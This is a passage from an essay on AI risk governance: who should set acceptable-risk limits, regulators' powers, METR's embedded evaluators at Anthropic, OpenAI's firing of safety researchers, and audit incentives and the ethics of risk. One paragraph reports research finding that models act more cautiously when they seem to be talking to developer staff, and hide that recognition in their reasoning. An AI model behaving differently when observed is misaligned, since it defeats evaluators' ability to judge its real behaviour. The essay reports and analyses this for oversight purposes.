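Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would go further by imposing a duty of care on AI companies, letting the government block unsafe models, and overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require some developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). That ability would help a regulator only if someone had the authority to order a shutdown.

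None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had been a major factor in their vote. Lau and colleagues also report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for the government to have the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The new Congress may therefore be more willing to give an agency that power.

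### Why a public body should set the limit

Regulators have a better claim than developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, because their authority comes from the people exposed to it. Voters elect the legislature that creates an agency and can change its instructions. Their votes count equally whether they use the product, compete with it or live near something it might damage. An agency usually has to publish its reasons, and people can challenge its decisions in court. A pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster using a chatbot has no similar power over the chatbot's developer.

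A public limit also binds every developer. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a law requiring both developers to spend the extra year on safety would leave both richer, and neither would have to trust the other or risk an antitrust suit. A public limit would also cover disasters too large for any company to pay for, which liability cannot deter.

Regulators' authority has limits, however. A model released in California can harm people in Kenya, who had no vote on Californian law. And a legislature that tells an agency only to keep risk "acceptable" leaves the value judgement to unelected officials. Those officials are still more accountable than a chief executive, but the democratic argument for regulators is strongest when elected politicians approve the specific limit on risk.

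### Thin expertise, capture and slow rules

Regulators may know too little to use their powers well. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, which also owns almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter said in a statement that the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200 (reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

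Money can solve part of this. The same statement praises Britain's AI Security Institute, which recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly and paying well above normal government rates. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. A regulator can put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a weak or confusing case counts against release. But an agency that can't tell a strong case from a weak one will still approve some bad products, and if it leaves the checking to the developer's staff, as American aviation regulators did with Boeing, it may never learn the crucial fact. Lack of expertise is therefore a serious objection to relying on approval or checking. It matters less for setting the limit, which requires good information about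 the downsides of a stricter limit but not the ability to build a model.

Regulators can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the normal outcome, because an industry cares intensely about its rules and the public hardly notices them. Hatheway has the same worry about AI. She objects that the White House planned to design its review with the companies it would be reviewing, and that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

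Governments can reduce capture by changing what an agency is responsible for. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a single American agency both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety. The government split the agency up after the spill. A published limit on risk also helps, because an official who accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000 when the limit is 1 in 10,000 can be asked to explain why. When an agency decides each case on its merits, outsiders will find it harder to notice that it has become lenient. These measures don't guarantee independence, but the alternative is to leave the decision to the industry, which has the same bias and no duty to be impartial.

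Rules can also go out of date, as the AI Act already shows. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The people who led the drafting of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. They recommend reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. The British figures have become much less dated. HSE has been able to use 1 in 10,000 since 1988 because it measures harm to people, and a death counts the same whatever technology causes it.

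### Dean Ball's objections to licensing

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes an FDA for AI. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he writes that the dangers of a general-purpose technology are so varied that one licensing body could hardly deal with them all. The FDA can assess whether a drug works against one disease, but a single AI model may write code, discuss medicines and handle a company's accounts. An agency that tried to license every use would need experts in almost everything.

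An agency could avoid much of this problem by issuing a narrower licence that covers only a few extreme dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Medical regulators would handle medical uses, and road safety agencies would handle cars. The EU's Code already singles out a short list of large-scale risks. But a chatbot that causes a hundred unconnected harms a day might need no licence, so courts and consumer agencies would still have to deal with those harms.

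Ball also objects that licensing concentrates too much power over a fundamental technology, and that both the AI industry and its opponents would put political pressure on whoever held that power. This objection seems harder to answer than the first.

Governments already intervene in AI companies without a licensing law. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. An administration that could also refuse a licence would have a much stronger means of rewarding friends and punishing critics.

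The usual protection against abuse of this power is to divide it. A legislature can set the limit, an agency whose heads have fixed terms can apply it, and courts can overturn decisions that the evidence doesn't support. An agency that can only withdraw products also has less power than one that licenses them, because it has to justify each intervention, whereas a licensing agency can stop a product by doing nothing. But withdrawing a model that millions of businesses rely on would still be drastic, and a government could abuse that power too.

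Rather than leave everything to developers, Ball proposes national transparency rules, government testing for security risks, and private organisations that check whether developers' claims about their safeguards are true. These measures would improve the risk estimate without creating a licensing body, but developers would still set the limit on acceptable risk. For example, a checker could confirm a developer's claim that its filters stop 95% of attacks, but the developer would decide whether 95% was enough.

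### Which powers governments have taken

The table covers general-purpose models at the end of 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

| | Sets the risk limit | Approves before release | Checks the developer's case | Can withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | No, the developer writes its own criteria | No | Yes, with access to the model | Yes |
| California and New York | No | No | Partly, through required disclosures and incident reports | No |
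| US federal government | No | No | Only in voluntary tests | No general power |

The EU has taken two of the four powers, and the American states have taken part of one. All of them still let developers set the limit on risk, although of the four powers, this is the one regulators have the best claim to and need the least technical expertise to use. The European Commission may find it hard to avoid setting a limit for long. If it orders a developer to withdraw a model that met the developer's own criteria, it will have to explain why those criteria allowed too much risk, and other developers will treat the explanation as a limit.

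## What outside evaluators and auditors can add

If the European Commission or another body set a risk limit for AI models, someone would still have to check whether a particular model met it, and an auditor could do that. An audit checks someone's claims against a standard that somebody else has set. When a company reports a profit of $1 billion, its auditor checks whether the records and the accounting rules support that figure, but doesn't decide how much profit the company should make. Likewise, an outside evaluator can tell a developer that it has underestimated a model's risk, but has no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

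METR, one of the research organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, reviewed a report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR studied the argument and some unpublished material, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

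An outside evaluator can find that a conclusion is badly supported without finding it false. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes METR as questioning the method of a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low. METR also had to decide how much support was adequate, which is partly a value judgement, so even a careful auditor can't rely on facts alone.

### METR's desks at Anthropic

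In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic as the first step of his plan to slow AI down. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). The evaluators would get desks, badges, company computers and direct access to staff, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their findings, but not a finding because it was unfavourable. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt evaluators with similar access.

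On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what they cover.

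Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

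The main advantage of embedded evaluators is that they can examine more than finished models. Amodei wants them to examine how a company trains its models, report incidents, and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. An evaluator who tested only finished models would have learned little about the break-ins of 2026, which happened during the developers' own tests. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only one week in July, but a permanent team with access to the logs could have chosen to examine the warning signs in May.

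Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for a public authority that can order the bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. If METR's staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, Anthropic would still decide whether to release it.

Critics also doubt that people can stay impartial about colleagues they see every day. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, says that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise them. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo still wants auditors to have access to people, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody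 to explain them can't get anything done. That access would probably bring some familiarity. Bank regulators often address this by moving supervisors to a different bank every few years, but an evaluator who had just learned one developer's systems would then have to learn another's.

Models may also behave differently for an evaluator. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing whom the model seemed to be talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the person appeared to work for an AI developer. The differences were small on average, but an evaluator using a desk and an account at Anthropic may look very much like an employee to a model. The effect has also become harder to detect, because newer models no longer write in their reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes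 did.

### A small field with close ties

Anthropic says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. METR meets the second condition better than most, since it says it takes no funding from the leading developers. Independence also depends on an evaluator's other business relationships. Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is an AI business owned by Accenture, which has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt its models. The partnership doesn't prove bias, but many countries restrict by law which other services financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

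Personal ties are harder to avoid. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the top developers. People in the field answer that it has always been small and that developers' former employees are well suited to the work.

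Auditors seem to need both expertise and independence, and this limits what any audit can achieve. Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. But very few people outside the developers know how to train a frontier model, so a team with no personal ties to the developers might lack the knowledge to find a serious mistake.

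Developers and evaluators have also argued over publication. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more flexible during the talks. The companies face a real difficulty, since information about how they trained a model may be useful to a competitor but also necessary for judging the model's risk. They may also want to keep their models' weaknesses from attackers.

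A columnist in the Financial Express proposed letting an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold from an evaluator's public report. The report would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for each redaction and any serious disagreement. This would be better than METR's right to object in public, because a reader who knows only that METR disputes a redaction can't tell which side is right. Someone other than the developer should choose the reviewer.

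### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Evaluators who rely on a company's staff for information need those staff to feel free to talk. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, including in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). They were Tomek Korbak, who worked on safety, and Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on alignment. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they were accused of passing confidential material to an outside safety group, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

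Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, when a small outside team worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job," as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, in which they said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and that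 the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details within weeks.

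Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. OpenAI normally keeps employment matters private, which protects former employees as well as the company but also prevents anyone from checking the accusation. The accounts don't entirely contradict each other, because the researchers could have broken a rule about sharing information while sincerely trying to help the evaluators.

Even if OpenAI was justified, an engineer who knows only that a colleague lost his job after working with METR may say less to the next evaluator. A written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would protect both sides, because employees would know beforehand which conversations were allowed. METR has proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff. Evaluators could ask more useful questions in these interviews than with a manager present, but only if the company could not later punish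 staff for their answers.

### Audits in the White House accord and in state bills

The accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September asks more companies to accept outside checks, but on looser terms. Each company promises to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess whether its safety controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor therefore judges the controls against the company's own intentions. If a company designed its filters to stop 60% of attacks and they did, the auditor could truthfully report that they were operating as intended.

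Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's board. The one-page text has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

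In SB 315, Illinois has gone further than the accord by providing for outside audits of large developers. California's SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any. Another Californian bill, AB 1405, would require auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct. Registration would help customers and officials learn who the auditors are, but it wouldn't show whether they were any good.

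Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI has backed the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on the most powerful models, which would require developers to embed outside evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei also asked for a law requiring audits and embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would prevent developers from ending an inconvenient arrangement, but it would not necessarily let anyone act on the results. According to thezvi, critics of a draft bill that leaked from Anthropic said it would make it extremely hard for the government to block a model.

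Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that American stockbroking firms have to join. It writes rules for these firms, can fine or expel them, and gets most of its money from their fees. A government agency supervises it. Legal compulsion matters because a careless developer could leave a voluntary body. Elon Musk suggested instead that rival companies, including Chinese ones, test one another's models. Rivals have the skill and motive to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them.

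Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a duty to fix what the tests find. Suppose, for example, that a developer wrongly judges one dangerous model in ten to be safe, and an independent evaluator would notice two-thirds of these mistakes. If the evaluator's warnings always stop a release, one dangerous model in 30 reaches the public. If the developer heeds only half of the warnings, one in 15 does.

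### Private regulators and liability protection

A more ambitious idea is to turn auditors into regulators. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that governments don't know enough to write detailed rules for AI, and that voters have no control over industries that write their own. They would therefore have the government set the goals of regulation and let private firms compete over how to meet them. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield then had a position at OpenAI.

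The government would set an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. A developer would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The private regulator could inspect the developer, impose requirements and collect fines. The government would supervise the market. For example, a private regulator of self-driving cars might receive data from every car and use its own AI to detect driving that made accidents more likely. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would attract investment in such tools, which they doubt governments would build.

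This plan separates the estimate from the limit more clearly than any arrangement in use, as long as the government states the limit precisely. But Hadfield and Clark also allow a government to describe the required outcome in words, such as a "reasonably low" rate of accidents. A private regulator would then have to decide what was reasonable while depending for its income on companies that wanted a lenient answer.

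Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, has proposed a voluntary version. The government would again set the outcomes and license "independent verification organisations", which would certify developers. Participating developers would get partial protection from certain kinds of lawsuit. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, was similar. It would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

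The protection is meant to persuade developers to join, since no law would force them to. It could also be fair to a developer that had met a demanding public standard, because a jury might otherwise decide after an accident that the standard had been too low. But it would shift losses onto victims. A pedestrian hit by a certified robotaxi might lose a claim that he could have won against an uncertified one, although he never agreed to the arrangement. Hadfield and Clark's version doesn't need this incentive, because it makes private regulation compulsory.

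The table compares the main arrangements. It describes the industry standards body as it would be if it followed the American financial model.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not the developer, METR says | Close to an employee's | METR, apart from redactions | Anthropic |
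| White House accord | Each company | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The company |
| Hadfield and Clark's private regulators | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | As the private regulator requires | Depends on the law | The private regulator, if its licence allows |
| Fathom's verifiers | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Whatever certification requires | Depends on the law | The developer, which would lose its protection if uncertified |
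| Industry standards body | The body itself | Member companies | Undecided | Undecided | The body, if membership is compulsory |

### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

In the two licensing plans, developers would choose and pay the people who judge them. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled home loans into securities and paid an agency to rate them. If one agency would not give a bundle the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant one. The government had certified the agencies, as it would certify Fathom's verifiers. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

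The same thing could happen with AI even if everyone obeyed the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that certification would save a developer $500 million a year in expected damages, but a strict verifier requires $200 million of extra safeguards that a lenient one would certify the product without. The developer saves $200 million by choosing the lenient verifier, so the strict one loses a customer and has to relax its demands or close.

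Scholl adds that buyers won't necessarily correct this. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire rules because he could be inside when it burns. A business that buys an AI model may prefer more features to more testing, because much of the harm would fall on other people. The penalties for bad audits also tend to be small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a $745,000 fine.

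Supporters can answer that a licence changes the verifier's incentives. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, the government would judge private regulators by results, and one whose clients kept causing accidents would lose its licence and its whole business. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that independent verifiers can "insulate the facts" from politics, leaving the coercive choices to government. Scholl thinks this is fanciful and points out that good evidence of vaccine safety did not keep vaccines out of politics. That objection seems too strong, because facts can be useful in a political argument even when they don't end it.

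The threat of losing a licence should work for harms that are common and soon visible, such as robotaxi collisions or fraudulent payments. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because a lenient verifier could certify models and collect fees for ten years without ever seeing a catastrophe. Similarly, the rating agencies' mistakes stayed mostly hidden while house prices rose, then appeared all at once.

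A public body could assign verifiers at random so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve.

### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Random assignment of auditors has been properly tested, though on factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required its more polluting plants to hire and pay outside auditors of their choice, who measured the pollution and reported it to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test random assignment instead, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

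The economists randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new audit system for two years. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were instead assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

The old system was corrupt. Its auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement probably came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

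The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish.

Several parts of this could carry over to AI. A government could charge every large developer a fee, pay evaluators from the pooled fees, and assign them at random. To keep some of the competition that Scholl wants to preserve, it could give more work to evaluators whose findings held up when a second team repeated the tests. Evaluators would then compete to be accurate rather than to please the developer.

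But repeated tests deter a lenient evaluator only if they reliably find its mistakes. Suppose that leniency brings an evaluator $10 million a year in extra business, that getting caught would cost it a licence worth $60 million, and that a second team repeats one audit in five. If the second team notices every bad audit, the average penalty is $12 million a year, more than the evaluator gains. If it notices only half of them, the penalty falls to $6 million and leniency is profitable. A technician can measure the smoke from a chimney twice and expect similar results, but there is no agreed standard for a rigorous audit of an AI model, and two honest teams might disagree about how dangerous a model is. The second team could more easily check simpler matters, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described or reported every incident in its logs.

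Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas only a handful of developers build the most advanced AI models and few organisations can evaluate them. Choosing at random among three evaluators would not achieve much if two of them had close ties to the developer. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators commit the kind of fraud found in Gujarat, so better incentives might improve their honesty less. A lack of time, access or skill may be a bigger problem for them, and paying them differently would only partly solve it.

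The auditors in Gujarat could also check plants against a state limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, so a plant emitting 300 had clearly failed. An honest evaluator could confirm OpenAI's figure for how often Astra refuses to give forbidden cyber help, but could not say whether the model had passed, because no public body has decided how often a model must refuse.

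## Why those who bear the risk may have a claim to set the limit

If auditors can't say how often a model must refuse dangerous requests, somebody else has to decide. Writers on risk have argued for decades that the people exposed to a danger should help set the limit on it. They give four reasons, which concern values, consent, the distribution of harm, and knowledge. These reasons are easy to confuse, but they support different rights, ranging from the right to veto a product to the right to be told why its maker released it.

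Nobody would need these rights if an analyst could work out the acceptable level of risk from existing data, as an engineer tried to do in 1969.

### Starr's factor of a thousand

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, the dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, assumed that society learns by trial and error how much danger to accept in return for a technology's benefits. If so, accident records show what people accept. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers what people want from what they do. Starr estimated the death rate for each of several activities and put a dollar value on its benefits, then compared voluntary activities, such as hunting and smoking, with involuntary ones.

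In 1969, Chauncey Starr found that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also found that the acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

A rule like this would make it much easier to set limits for AI. If users of the imaginary chatbot accept a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the limit for people who never chose to use it would be 1 in 14 million, without anyone having to ask them.

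Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and got different results. Voluntary risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit, not the third power as Starr had found. The involuntary curve had only four points, for motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so its position on the chart was arbitrary. Without it, the other three points fitted roughly a sixth power. Curves with such different slopes cross, so the gap between them is not constant. Doubling the benefit would change it about twentyfold.

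The benefits were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gave about $100. Under Starr's cube rule, this tenfold difference alone would change the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the gap he claimed to have found. Otway and Cohen add that Starr gave proper warnings with his results, but that people who cited him often left the warnings out.

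Even with better data, people's behaviour would not show that they find a risk acceptable. They act on the danger they perceive, which may be very different from the real one, and they may take a dangerous job because they can't find another.

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues directly asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. The participants thought that most of the existing risks were too high, which is a serious problem for Starr's assumption that a society has already settled on levels it accepts. But Starr was partly right, because the levels they called acceptable did rise with the benefits. They also applied a stricter standard to involuntary risks, as he had predicted,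 though they did the same for risks that were new, poorly understood or hard to control.

The survey covered only 76 members of one civic group, who don't represent the public, and they gave up nothing by saying that a risk should be lower. Still, it is a reason not to treat use of a product as approval of its risks. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but that doesn't show that they find the risks acceptable, let alone that people who don't use chatbots do.

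### Expertise and values

In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Slovic and three other researchers examined three ways of deciding whether a technology is safe enough: relying on professionals' judgement, copying the levels of risk that society already tolerates, and using formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis. They concluded that none was free of value judgements and none was enough by itself. In *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, Cole and Withey (1981) were also doubtful about using formal methods to settle public controversies.

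*Acceptable Risk* argues that people accept options, not risks. A medicine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing the patient may be acceptable if it is the only treatment for a fatal disease, but not if another medicine works as well and is safer. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore can't be decided from its probability alone. It also depends on what else is available and on how much people care about each consequence. Someone who is good at measuring the danger has no special authority on how much people care.

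Analysts even have to choose the unit of measurement. They often multiply the probability of a harm by its size, which requires measuring very different harms on a common scale. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that some analysts use years of healthy life and others use money, and that critics think both depend on controversial values. An analyst comparing a chatbot that gives bad medical advice with one that helps fraudsters has to decide how many stolen pensions are as bad as one death.

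Levy and Perl build this distinction into their proposal for certifying AI systems. An authority would first set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the product has to work. They call this a normative act. Engineers would then test whether the product met that limit. But the authority would be an official body, not the people exposed to the failures.

Their proposal is consistent with the argument from values, which shows that engineers have no special claim to set the limit but doesn't show that anyone else has one. A defender of expert decisions could say that most people are no better at ethics than engineers are. Van de Poel (2025) points out that decisions about risk involve moral uncertainty, such as whether to pursue the greatest total good or protect individual rights. If such questions have right answers, a panel of philosophers might find them more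 often than a crowd would.

The usual reply is that nobody has an agreed way to identify moral experts. We can't check a philosopher's view on how many deaths are tolerable the way we can check an engineer's predictions against later failures. Where people disagree and nobody has better credentials, giving each person an equal say seems fair. But this is a general argument for democracy. It supports a vote for every citizen, including those the product will never endanger, so it gives the people at risk no special claim.

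### Consent

The people at risk have a stronger claim to set the limit if the problem is what one person may do to another. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) observes that supporters of nuclear power tend to use "risk" as a noun and stress how small the risk is, while opponents use it as a verb and object to anyone risking a disaster. He thinks both uses matter. People take risks or impose them on others, and it makes a moral difference whether someone trying to get rich gambles with their own life or someone else's.

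Hansson starts from a right not to be endangered by the actions of others. Other considerations can override this right, but anyone who wants to impose a risk must say which considerations do so. Ordinary risk analysis requires only that the total benefits outweigh the total risks, whereas Hansson requires a reason for exposing a particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith.

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued in *Risk and Rationality* (1991) that companies and governments should not impose serious dangers on communities without their informed consent, just as a doctor needs a patient's informed consent before an operation. When the evidence is unclear, she would rather reject a harmless technology than accept a harmful one, because the people exposed usually know less than the producer and have less power to avoid the danger. For AI, this would put the burden of proof on the developer.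 Munthe (1997) lists her among several writers who proposed that involuntary risks are less acceptable than voluntary ones.

But a rule that required everyone's consent would forbid almost everything. Anyone who drives through a town slightly increases the chance that a resident will die in an accident, so every resident could veto every driver. If each of a town's 10,000 residents had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to let the others drive, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. Hansson adds that the drivers could retaliate by vetoing their neighbours' coal fires, producing "a society of stalemates".

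Banning an AI product can also put people at risk. If a hospital's AI system catches cancers that doctors miss, keeping it out endangers some patients, and they could veto the ban. Every option, including doing nothing, would then be forbidden.

If very small risks are to be exempt from consent, someone has to decide how small is small enough. Hansson reports the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that the traditional view of rights has no obvious way to do this, because on that view stealing even a pin from someone violates his rights. Society can choose a cut-off, such as one in a million, but the reason for choosing it has to come from outside that view.

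Another way is to work out what people would agree to under fair conditions, without asking them. Hansson doubts this works, because people reason differently about uncertainty. A cautious person might reject any product with even a small chance of catastrophe, while someone else might accept it if the average result was good. If a theorist assumes everyone would reason the same way, the conclusion depends on that way of reasoning, not on consent.

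### Who gains and who bears the danger

A product can have large benefits overall and still make some people worse off. Hansson gives the example of a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole country outweigh its damage to health. The neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive only a small share of the benefit, but a calculation of total benefits and harms does not show this.

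The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has 50 million adults, 40 million of whom use chatbots and each get benefits worth $500 a year. Fraudsters also use chatbots, which costs adults an average of $60 each a year.

| | Users | Non-users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adults | 40 million | 10 million | 50 million |
| Benefits | $20 billion | None | $20 billion |
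| Losses from fraud | $2.4 billion | $600 million | $3 billion |
| Net result | +$17.6 billion | −$600 million | +$17 billion |

The country gains $17 billion, but each non-user can expect to lose an average of $60. A charge of $15 on each user would raise enough to cover those losses. But if the average came from one person in a thousand losing $60,000, paying every non-user $60 would be a poor settlement, because it would hardly help the victims, who would need insurance.

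Hansson also describes a case in which fairness conflicts with saving lives. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory. If the only qualified repairman goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If the factory releases the gas instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about ten of them will probably die. Sending the repairman minimises the expected deaths, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to impose that risk on one man.

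Many people would disagree with him at those odds. The example is also awkward for critics of AI, because a chatbot that slightly endangers millions of people is more like the release of the gas than the order to the repairman. The complaint about distribution is strongest when a product's victims come mainly from one group, such as old people whom fraudsters target because they are easier to deceive.

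Analysts may not see that a group bears an unfair share of the risk if they never look for it. Fry argues that the idea of risk contains assumptions about whose interests matter most, and that regulation based on it can exclude marginalised people. But a fair-minded official could correct for this by publishing separate figures for each group. An unfair distribution of risk is a reason to change the limit, but it doesn't follow that the people who lose from it must set the new one.

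### Hansson's fair system of risks

Hansson answers the consent objection by judging the whole system of risks a person lives under rather than each risk separately. He reaches this answer by trying five rules in turn.

| Nobody should face a risk unless... | What follows |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | A factory may endanger its neighbours for other people's gain |
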